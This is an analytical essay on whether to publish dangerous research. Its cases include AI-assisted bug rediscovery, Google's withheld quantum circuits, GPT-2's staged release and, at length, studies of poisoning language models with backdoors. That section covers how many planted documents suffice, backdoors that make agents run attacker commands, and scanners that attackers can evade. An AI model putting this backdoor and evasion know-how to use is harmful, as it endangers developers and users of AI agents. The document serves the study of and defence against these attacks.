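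The other case is Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* describes how Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately on 30 April 2026, under an embargo due to last until 12 May, but an unrelated person published an exploit on 7 May. That person had been studying a related flaw and found this one through public changes to the kernel's code, according to Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*. He said in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that he had broken the embargo by accident. Nobody had told him about the flaw, but he had seen traces of other people's work on it. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so such traces probably reveal more than they used to.

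Controlled tests provide clearer evidence because the researchers know what each model was shown. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had discovered and asked ten cheap models to find them again. They named the files to examine but gave no hints about the flaws. The best model rediscovered 65 over four attempts, and all ten models together found 85.

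The models agreed much more on some flaws than on others. When they also received a short briefing on the code, they all found the same 21 flaws and all missed the same 11. Most of the 21 were in web applications, and most of the 11 were in C programs such as encryption libraries. Results also varied between attempts by the same model, with a single attempt finding, on average, 68 percent of the flaws that the model found in four attempts.

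Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned small JavaScript programs five times each. Of the known flaws that a model found at least once, 85 percent appeared in all five scans, compared with only 14 percent of its additional reports. Some of those additional reports were probably mistakes, and mistakes are likely to vary between scans. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) counted only findings that reviewers had confirmed, and the overlap between two runs of the same model still ranged from 35 to 83 percent.

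A more capable model can find flaws that other models miss. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 one, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 none, even though the testers pointed each model to the right file. Six flaws are too few to establish an exact ranking.

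It is therefore reasonable to assume that others will soon find an easy flaw in a popular program, but not that they will soon find every flaw a language model finds. Rediscovery was probably more frequent in *HoF-Bench* and the Mythos comparison than it would be unprompted, because the testers had already chosen the file, whereas an attacker has to decide where to look. Finding a dangerous research idea depends even more on that choice, because a fraudster has no list of questions to work from and doesn't know that one of them has a dangerous answer.

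### How soon AI laboratories match one another

AI methods have no equivalent of a vendor's list of duplicate reports. The nearest evidence is how long one laboratory takes to match another's announced result. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and published test scores that improved with more training and more time to reason, but it withheld the details of the method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the trained model and an account of how it had made the model.

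The 130 days between OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's release of R1 don't show how long independent rediscovery would take. The announcement was an existence disclosure, from which competitors learned that the approach worked and its general direction. DeepSeek may already have been heading that way, since it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a copy. The episode does show that a very capable laboratory can catch up within months of an existence disclosure, and others could then learn the method from DeepSeek's paper.

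Estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones raise the same difficulty. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) gives about 6 to 12 months. The estimates cover different skills and were made at different times, so they don't necessarily conflict.

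A lag in capability is the time another model takes to reach the same score. A model can reach that score without anyone rediscovering a particular withheld idea. Its makers may have used a different method, read a competitor's paper, hired someone who knew the method or trained on another model's answers. Even when the lag is only a few months, the gap on a hard task can be large. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best closed model found 116 distinct flaws on a fixed budget, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each.

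The lag does help estimate how soon an attacker will have a tool as strong as the researcher's own. If a current closed model suggested the dangerous idea to her, attackers may have models of similar strength without safeguards before the next summer, though they would still need to ask the right question.

### Google's withheld circuits

In 2026 researchers at Google made an unusually careful existence disclosure about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, encrypted messages and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. A cryptocurrency user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which authorises payments. Ordinary computers can't work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could do it using Shor's algorithm.

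How soon a quantum computer capable of the attack might be built depends partly on how large it has to be. Researchers measure the size of an attack in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, which are elementary operations that largely determine the running time. A quantum circuit (the list of operations the machine performs) that needs fewer logical qubits or Toffoli gates brings the attack nearer without any progress in hardware.

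Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a circuit that cut the computing resources needed for a quantum attack on cryptography by roughly a factor of ten. He recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had published similar improvements before and meant to publish this one, but met objections. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that a machine able to run such attacks would exist within years. If one were built that soon, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and details of the circuit might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack required and a proof that the circuits existed, but keep the circuits secret.

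Google announced the result on 31 March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave two versions of the attack, one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new versions. The paper argued that defenders needed to know this because overestimating the resources required for an attack would encourage them to wait. They did not need the circuits, since the remedy, switching to quantum-resistant cryptography, was already known.

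An ordinary embargo would have been too short, because millions of users and several decentralised networks had to adopt new cryptography, which would take years. Google therefore withheld the circuits without setting a release date. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) also said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose such results the same way.

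#### Proving that a secret exists

An unsupported claim would have been hard to believe, and a false one could have panicked cryptocurrency holders. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

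Google's secret input was its circuit. The program checked that the circuit gave the right answers on about 9,000 random inputs, and counted its qubits and gates. The program generated these inputs from the circuit itself so that no one could choose easy tests. The circuit covered only one step of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve, but this step accounts for most of the attack's computation and the rest is well known.

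On 17 April Trail of Bits, a security firm, published a forged proof that appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have been a huge improvement if real. The firm had exploited bugs in Google's checking program that made it miscount the gates and accept operations no quantum computer could perform. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but for two weeks Google's proof had given readers less assurance than they supposed. Trail of Bits said that such proofs require people to trust programmers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

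#### Reproducing the circuits

At the beginning of June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published comparable circuits in full. The table uses the counts from his paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The last column applies his formula for the whole attack, which repeats the point addition 28 times with some extra work each time.

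| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

His versions need about 1.5 percent more qubits and about 10 percent fewer gates. He also released the code so that others could reproduce the result, as was usual in earlier work on the subject. He noted Google's reasons for secrecy but did not discuss them fully in his paper.

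Gidney congratulated him the same day and concluded that "we should just publish openly". Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, partly because Google had already revealed the main idea. In October 2025 the company had published *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, on a different quantum algorithm that also relies heavily on multiplication. Its abstract mentioned that the improvements applied to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm, the problem elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. Circuits for different purposes use the same components, so Google would have had to withhold other, apparently harmless results to protect one secret.

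#### Gidney's reasons for publishing openly

Gidney gives three reasons why this kind of disclosure would fail even without such a leak. Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And criminals or hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

There is good evidence that the announcement drew attention, since it led directly to an open contest, ECDSA.Fail, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to design more efficient circuits for the same step. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry's qubits multiplied by its gates came to half Google's figure. The contest's rules made the task somewhat easier, but a version adapted to the real attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits.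 Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's, so not everyone behind the secret continued to favour secrecy.

The contest is weaker evidence that attention alone would have uncovered the secret. Gidney described it as still being set up on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, and its entries built on the method Google had published in October. The contest does show how quickly a crowd with AI agents can improve a design once anyone can score a proposed solution automatically.

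Gidney illustrates the value of knowing that a solution exists with the story of George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. One exceptional student's story can't establish how large the effect is. Trail of Bits provides a more specific example. While working on its forgery, the firm compared Google's qubit counts with earlier designs and worked out which source of wasted memory Google must have eliminated. The published figures had narrowed the search, even though the proof itself revealed nothing important about the method.

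A later existence disclosure followed a similar course. Quantumzeitgeist reports, from the company's account, that an AI system called WarpSpeed produced a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 gates, and that its makers withheld the design and released another zero-knowledge proof instead. At the time, the best score in the open contest was about 25 percent worse than WarpSpeed's, and typical improvements had shrunk to 0.05 percent. A new technique then brought the contest's best score to within 5 percent of WarpSpeed's. The announcement may have spurred the contestants on, or they may simply have had a good idea.

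The danger of coercion is different, because it threatens the researcher's safety and would exist even if nobody could rediscover the idea. It is also remote for now, since a stolen circuit is of little use without a quantum computer to run it on, and Gidney himself is imagining a world where such machines exist.

These reasons are only arguments against announcing a result while withholding the method. They don't show that open publication is better than silence, which also avoids drawing attention, reveals no solution and gives nobody a target. The case for openness over silence also requires that defenders need a credible estimate of the resources an attack would take. Ivezic (2026) makes this argument in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, saying that once Schrottenloher had published, people planning the change to new cryptography could inspect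 the circuits instead of trusting Google. Ivezic's consulting firm sells help with that change, but the argument is sound regardless of his interest.

#### How much the case proves

The reproduction took two months, and conditions favoured it. The main idea was already in print, and Schrottenloher credits an earlier paper for it. He was also one of the people best placed to notice it. He and two colleagues had already designed the attack with the fewest qubits then known, though it needed far more gates. Quantum computing is a tiny field, as Gidney says, so a few specialists follow nearly everything that appears. This makes it easy for one of them to connect two papers, but it also means few attackers could do the same.

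No one can know how long the idea would have stayed secret if Google had announced nothing. The closest comparison is the time before the announcement. Gidney had his circuit for about nine months before March 2026, and the key technique was public for the last five of them, yet nobody published a match. After the announcement, a match took two months. This is consistent with the announcement speeding things up, but a single case could easily have turned out this way by chance. Other groups were working on the problem without being prompted by the announcement. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues on reducing the attack's memory that came out days after Google's paper, too soon to have been a response to it.

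Exactly how soon others would have found the idea may not have mattered much for Google's purposes. The company plans to complete its own move to new cryptography in 2029, and cryptocurrency networks may take longer. Even if the idea had stayed secret for a year instead of two months, others would have found it well before these moves were complete. Withholding it would have been more useful if the moves took only weeks.

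The case is also poor evidence for the premise that attackers would find the idea. The person known to have found it was an academic who published it, and Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard that possibility. Google had, in effect, followed their advice by choosing the policy it wanted the whole field to adopt and asking other teams to join. The secret ended because one team did not. A researcher deciding whether to withhold a similar idea would be unwise to count on every other team to withhold it too, even with the backing of a company as large as Google.

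## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Even if attackers would soon find an idea anyway, publishing it improves security only if defenders can use what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an offence-defence balance of knowledge, meaning whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and break it down into factors a researcher can consider one at a time. They look only at security, but openness also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that somewhat harms security may still be worth publishing.

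### The factors

Prior possession, which means already having an idea or being about to get it without the publication, matters for defenders as well as attackers. Defenders learn nothing new from a warning about a technology's single, obvious misuse, but they may badly need one about a particular hidden weakness in a system that has many.

Attackers and defenders also have to understand published research and apply it before it helps them. Few fraudsters read papers on speech synthesis, and some who do wouldn't understand them. A publication that contains everything an attack requires is more dangerous than one whose readers must still supply equipment, money and know-how. Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. For instance, fraudsters can study the design of a system that detects cloned voices to learn what their recordings have to get past.

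The other factors concern defenders alone. Publication helps defenders more if it brings in more people to work on a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source programmers with armies. Programmers publish their code partly because outsiders find and fix its flaws, but an army would learn little from outsiders about where to lay its mines.

It also matters whether an effective defence exists. A small change may remove a superficial weakness, but not one built into the way a system works. Defenders can stop some attacks if they detect them in time, while others would overwhelm any defence. People also have to adopt the defence. A company can change its website's code in one place, whereas new locks or habits require thousands of people to act.

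Shevlane and Dafoe give no rule for combining the factors, but defenders benefit only if every step on their side succeeds. Someone has to read the warning, work on the problem, find a defence and get people to adopt it. If any of these steps is impossible, the others don't matter. If each had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time.

### The Goldilocks zone

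Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of ability in which people can apply an idea but could not have found it themselves. Publication doesn't help attackers outside this range, because they either can't use the idea or could have found it on their own.

Let a be the chance that an attacker could apply the idea once told of it, and d the chance that he would have found it anyway. If the two are independent, publication raises the chance that he can attack by

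a(1 − d)

Suppose that a is 0.05 for a petty fraudster, 0.7 for a gang with a good programmer and 0.95 for a state agency, and that d is 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for the same three. The table shows how much each would gain from three disclosures. In the middle column, working code raises a to 0.6 for the fraudster and 0.9 for the gang. In the last column, nobody outside a few scientific groups could have had the idea, so d is 0 for all three.

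| Attacker | The idea alone | The idea with working code | An idea that only a few scientists could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraudster | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gang with a programmer | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| State agency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish the "script kiddie" case, named after unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, in which anyone can apply the knowledge, from the "Einstein" case, in which almost nobody could discover it. The number of attackers of each kind also matters. Petty fraudsters vastly outnumber state agencies, so code that even slightly raises the fraudsters' chances of success may do more harm than an insight that helps a few experts. AI agents that write code also help unskilled attackers.

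Like attackers, defenders gain most from a paper when they can use its insight but would not have found it themselves. A large technology company with its own AI researchers may well find the insight unaided, and would then learn little from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders in AI are often companies of this kind, and they count this as a reason to expect less benefit from publication.

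### A software bug, a master key and a centrifuge

Publishing a software bug compares well on almost every factor, because other people are fairly likely to find the bug anyway and it is usually easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the case for publishing such bugs is reasonable, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in mechanical locks. Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door, and Blaze showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Building owners use them for convenience, and someone would have to change the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He had followed the custom of computer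 security, where flaws are easier to repair than they are in locks. An owner who read the paper could at least decide whether the convenience was worth the risk, but tenants generally couldn't make that choice.

Defenders gain almost nothing from published research on uranium enrichment. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone should have published such research in the 1960s. Publication would have made it easier for countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, and a centrifuge blueprint would not have helped anyone build a better shelter. People planning shelters need to know how large the explosions are and that radiation is a danger, but a government can publish those facts without explaining how to make a bomb. Nuclear weapons may also deter an attack, which complicates the judgement but doesn't make enrichment research defensive knowledge.

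### Habits that nobody can patch

AI automates things that people do, such as speaking, writing and playing poker, so a convincing system can take a person's place on the telephone, in a bank's chat window or on a social network. The weakness it exploits is often a useful habit, such as recognising a colleague by voice. That habit saves time and is nearly always safe, so people would lose something by giving it up, even if they could. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, much AI research resembles the locks more than the software bug.

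Some researchers proposed warning the public that much of what they read might be fake. Readers would then have to check more of it themselves, and they might stop believing things that are true. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that telling people to decide for themselves empowers people who have no good options.

Others hoped that software could detect AI-made speech or text. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, particularly if it is freely available. They also argue that a detector that works in a laboratory may be impractical elsewhere. To detect cloned voices, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms.

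In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases where misuse is possible, and more often than it does in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, and it rests on argument and examples rather than a count of cases. Their conclusion is also about AI research in general. Some weaknesses in AI systems are technical flaws that a few companies could repair, and the comparison with software is fairer for those.

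### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent test of these ideas. Between February and November, the company released four versions of increasing size, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.5 billion. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next, and hoped others would use that time to prepare.

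OpenAI watched forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed too little technical understanding to benefit from the model's release. State-backed groups were probably skilled enough not to need it, but OpenAI couldn't observe them. OpenAI was most concerned about people with moderate programming skills, who could have built a spam tool around a released model, although it judged the immediate danger from them to be small.

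#### Replications

GPT-2 was hard to keep secret. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated it. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich had intended to publish his version but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

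However, they adapted the code that the University of Washington team had published with Grover, its fake-news generator, and left most of its settings unchanged. The Washington team had released that code to help defenders, but it also made GPT-2, which another team was withholding, easier to reproduce. Anyone with their budget could have done the same, but the episode is weaker evidence of how hard GPT-2 would have been to rebuild if every team had withheld its code.

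#### The case for releasing Grover

The technical argument for releasing Grover was that a good generator also makes a good detector. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best other detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73 percent accuracy, while Grover reached 92 percent. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers wrote that the danger was still limited, because a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep the articles on message. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so he expected any serious adversary to build something bigger. His team released the code and the smaller models to everyone, and at first gave the largest only to research groups that applied, more than 30 in all. Even so, he wanted the field to discourage researchers from releasing attacks before there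 were defences to accompany them.

The cost argument covers only attackers who could train their own model, but a free model also helps those who couldn't. The detection argument is weaker than the 92 percent figure suggests. When the Grover team removed the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest GPT-2's output, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to be usable. If a website had a million articles, a thousand of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds would flag 950 machine-written articles and nearly 50,000 human-written ones. At 99.9 percent, it would flag 999 of each.

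#### What became of the feared harms

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though misuse was possible. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In one Cornell study, 72 percent of readers judged selected GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for *New York Times* articles. But readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the previous model's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), so OpenAI saw little to gain by withholding it any longer.

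The evidence can't show whether the fears were baseless or the delay worked, because OpenAI was still withholding the largest model during most of the period it monitored and could not see the most capable attackers. In June 2024 Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director during that period, reflected on how hard it had been to judge the severity of harms that people had only imagined, and on the danger of basing policy on them (recounted in Willison, 2024).

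Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a line of research by its first model. Critics had called GPT-2 harmless because it was hard to steer, yet two models from the same year, one of them Grover, already let users specify details such as an article's title. Withholding a model like GPT-2 at best delays others' access to similar models, because training costs also fall. Willison (2024) reports that by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had never withheld, in 90 minutes for $20.

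Clark had defended the staged release in MIT Technology Review as a precedent for higher-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped to build Grover, praised the intention but wondered whether the fanfare was warranted. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that somebody leaked the model 12 days after the company first let people use it online. Openness also had benefits unrelated to security. Researchers were downloading the dataset from the replication nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

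### The 2025 data-poisoning study

A more recent disclosure concerns poisoning, in which an attacker tries to plant harmful material in the enormous amounts of public web text that developers use to train language models. Poisoning may give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

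In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. One hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish.

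#### The reasons for publishing

The team acknowledged that publication might encourage attackers. It gave several reasons for going ahead, each of which corresponds to a factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

- *Prior possession.* The attacks were already in the literature. The German news site heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* also mentions a Russian network, known as Pravda, that aims to get propaganda into training data, so at least one likely attacker had the general idea.
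- *Ability to apply.* The team released no code or data and had not shown that a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic added that the number of documents was never an attacker's main problem. The hard part was getting any document into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.
- *Availability of a defence.* Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first, after which the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model.
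- *Need for a warning.* Developers who thought the attack impossible at scale would not defend against it.

The relatively small number of organisations that train large models from scratch also favours publication, although the team did not stress this. A handful of developers could protect a great many users by filtering their data better, whereas no similarly small group could protect bank customers from cloned voices.

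The warning spread, but Fortune (2025) misreported it, saying the attack had worked on the largest models on the market. The team had tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and said it didn't know whether the pattern would continue in larger ones.

#### What later work did to those reasons

The claim about access to training data held up only in part. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that only about 0.13 percent of the material an attacker tried to plant by one common route would reach the training data. Access is a bottleneck, but they concluded that an attacker could overcome it by working at scale. This also weakens Anthropic's argument that the number of documents hardly matters. If an attacker can't guarantee that any given page will get through, the size of the campaign depends on how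 many documents must do so. Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 documents to estimate that size, and defenders need the same figure to judge how realistic the threat is.

Inspecting the data turned out to be less reliable than the team had suggested. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) described a different kind of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They say that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker altered a dataset can't filter the poison out, and they recommend examining the trained model as well.

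Inspecting the model detects some backdoors. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for models whose files are available, which looks for a trigger without knowing it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But Microsoft warned that it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, and advised against relying on it alone. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a published scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 models poisoned without an explicit trigger.

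An attacker can also study the defence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that examining the models' parameters revealed part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in 0 of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the method. Publishing both results was honest and useful to other defenders, but it also let attackers know that the method could be beaten.

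Nobody had shown a complete attack at the time of the 2025 study, but that reassurance ended a year later. In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported backdoors that survived later training on clean data and made an AI agent run an attacker's command. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, and each model was given 32 attempts at each test request. The most effective backdoor worked at least once on 93 percent of requests for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, and on 13 percent for the smallest.

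These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for a serious attack. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a less effective kind of trigger, the attack succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time. Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after later training, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The difference may be because Graf and colleagues planted a slight preference for one company over another instead of a fixed command.

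Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost all the poison, and that checking an agent's actions before it takes them is more practical. A company can limit what the agent may access, or require a person to approve risky commands. These checks work without finding the backdoor, but every organisation that runs agents has to adopt them, so the defence is less centralised than it first appeared. Hu and colleagues also published their code, which the 2025 team had declined to do. Published code helps less skilled attackers most, but it also saves defenders from having to rebuild an attack before testing against it.

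On balance, the 2025 team was too optimistic about how easily defenders could solve the problem by inspection. Its argument that defenders needed a warning has held up better, because later results made the threat look more serious.

### Preparing for an unknown attack

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the difficulty of defending against AI misuse as a reason for caution about publishing. A defender could instead see it as a reason to publish early, because nobody can prepare for an attack they don't know about, and the longer a defence takes, the sooner work on it needs to start. Before October 2025, a developer might have relied on the size of its training data for protection, and without publication that mistake would have gone uncorrected.

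In the voice-cloning example, silence led to 25 months of expected exposure when attackers were unlikely to find the idea. Publication gave them the idea in two months on average, so it would reduce expected exposure only if it got a defence into use within about 27 months. Publishing can therefore be the better choice even when a defence is slow, provided that the alarm speeds it up enough. The argument fails if no defence is possible, as with enrichment.

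It also supports telling defenders, but not necessarily everyone. The 2025 team could have written privately to the main developers of large models, but that would have reached only the defenders the team thought of. Khilar, who has no institutional affiliation, would probably not have been among them. Public disclosure is most valuable when useful defenders are hard to identify in advance. It isn't certain, however, how much of the later work on poisoning was prompted by the 2025 study. Microsoft's announcement refers to earlier research by Anthropic on hidden behaviours in models, so its scanner might have appeared without the 2025 study.

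Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing before AI agents could do much of a programmer's work. Agents now speed up both attacks and software repairs, but they do little to speed up changes in a bank's procedures. The pessimistic view is therefore less convincing for poisoning, where much of the defence is software, than for voice cloning.

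## Closing the window before publishing

In the bank example, private notice kept the idea from most fraudsters, but the banks took nine months to act because nobody was pressing them. The speech researcher could press them by setting a date for publication. Suppose this deadline worked as well as publication and got a defence into use within six months. Expected exposure would then be 0.3 months if attackers were unlikely to find the idea, compared with 0.8 months without a deadline. If attackers were about to find it, exposure would be 4.1 months, the same as after immediate publication. On these numbers, a private warning with a deadline is never worse than publishing at once, as long as the banks meet the deadline.

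### Why the finder sets a deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor in enough detail to reproduce it. Shortly before releasing a patch, the vendor may share it with other companies that package the software, so all their customers can update at the same time. If the vendor has no patch by the deadline, the finder publishes anyway.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the usual deadline for fixing them. From 2021 it also gave users 30 days to install a patch before publishing the details.

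Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice of deadline. A planner, such as CERT/CC, chooses a protected period T, and the vendor then chooses the time τ at which to release a patch. Hurrying is expensive, so the cost of the patch, C(τ), falls as τ grows. Customers' losses from attacks, L(τ, T), rise the longer they go without a patch, and rise much faster once the flaw is public. The vendor feels only a fraction λ of those losses, through lost sales and damage to its reputation. It therefore minimises

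C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

while the planner wants to minimise

C(τ) + L(τ, T)

Because λ is less than one, the vendor normally patches later than the planner would like. The planner can't write the patch but can shorten T, which increases the vendor's losses from delay.

A hypothetical example shows why the best deadline lies between instant publication and secrecy. Suppose a patch released after τ months costs 36/τ million dollars. Until the patch is released, customers lose $1 million a month while the flaw is secret and $16 million a month once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

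| Deadline | Patch released after | Cost of patch ($m) | Customers' losses ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Immediate publication | 3 months | 12 | 48 | 60 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes a year to fix the flaw. A six-month deadline halves the delay, and customers gain more than the vendor spends. The vendor misses a one-month deadline, because finishing in less than three months would cost it more than its share of the losses. Customers are then exposed for two months to everyone who has read the published details.

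The best deadline gets shorter if attackers find secret flaws more easily. If losses during the secret period rose to $4 million a month, a three-month deadline would cost $24 million in total and a six-month deadline $30 million. The paper also found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

### Rescorla's doubt

Arora and his colleagues assumed someone had found a flaw and asked when to disclose it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws reduces harm at all. Even when a patch comes out with the announcement, many system owners don't install it for months, while attackers already know what to look for.

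Let C_pub be the cost of break-ins after an announcement, and C_priv the extra cost if a small group of attackers has already been exploiting the flaw in secret. A finder who discloses the flaw brings about C_pub for certain. If she says nothing, attackers may rediscover it with probability p, in which case users suffer both costs. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

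If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p, the probability that someone rediscovers the flaw during the software's life, must exceed 80 percent.

Disclosure might still be worthwhile if each repair left noticeably fewer flaws for attackers to find. Rescorla fitted statistical models to the dates when people reported flaws in particular software releases. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If so, there were too many flaws for repairs to noticeably reduce the number, and two people would seldom find the same one.

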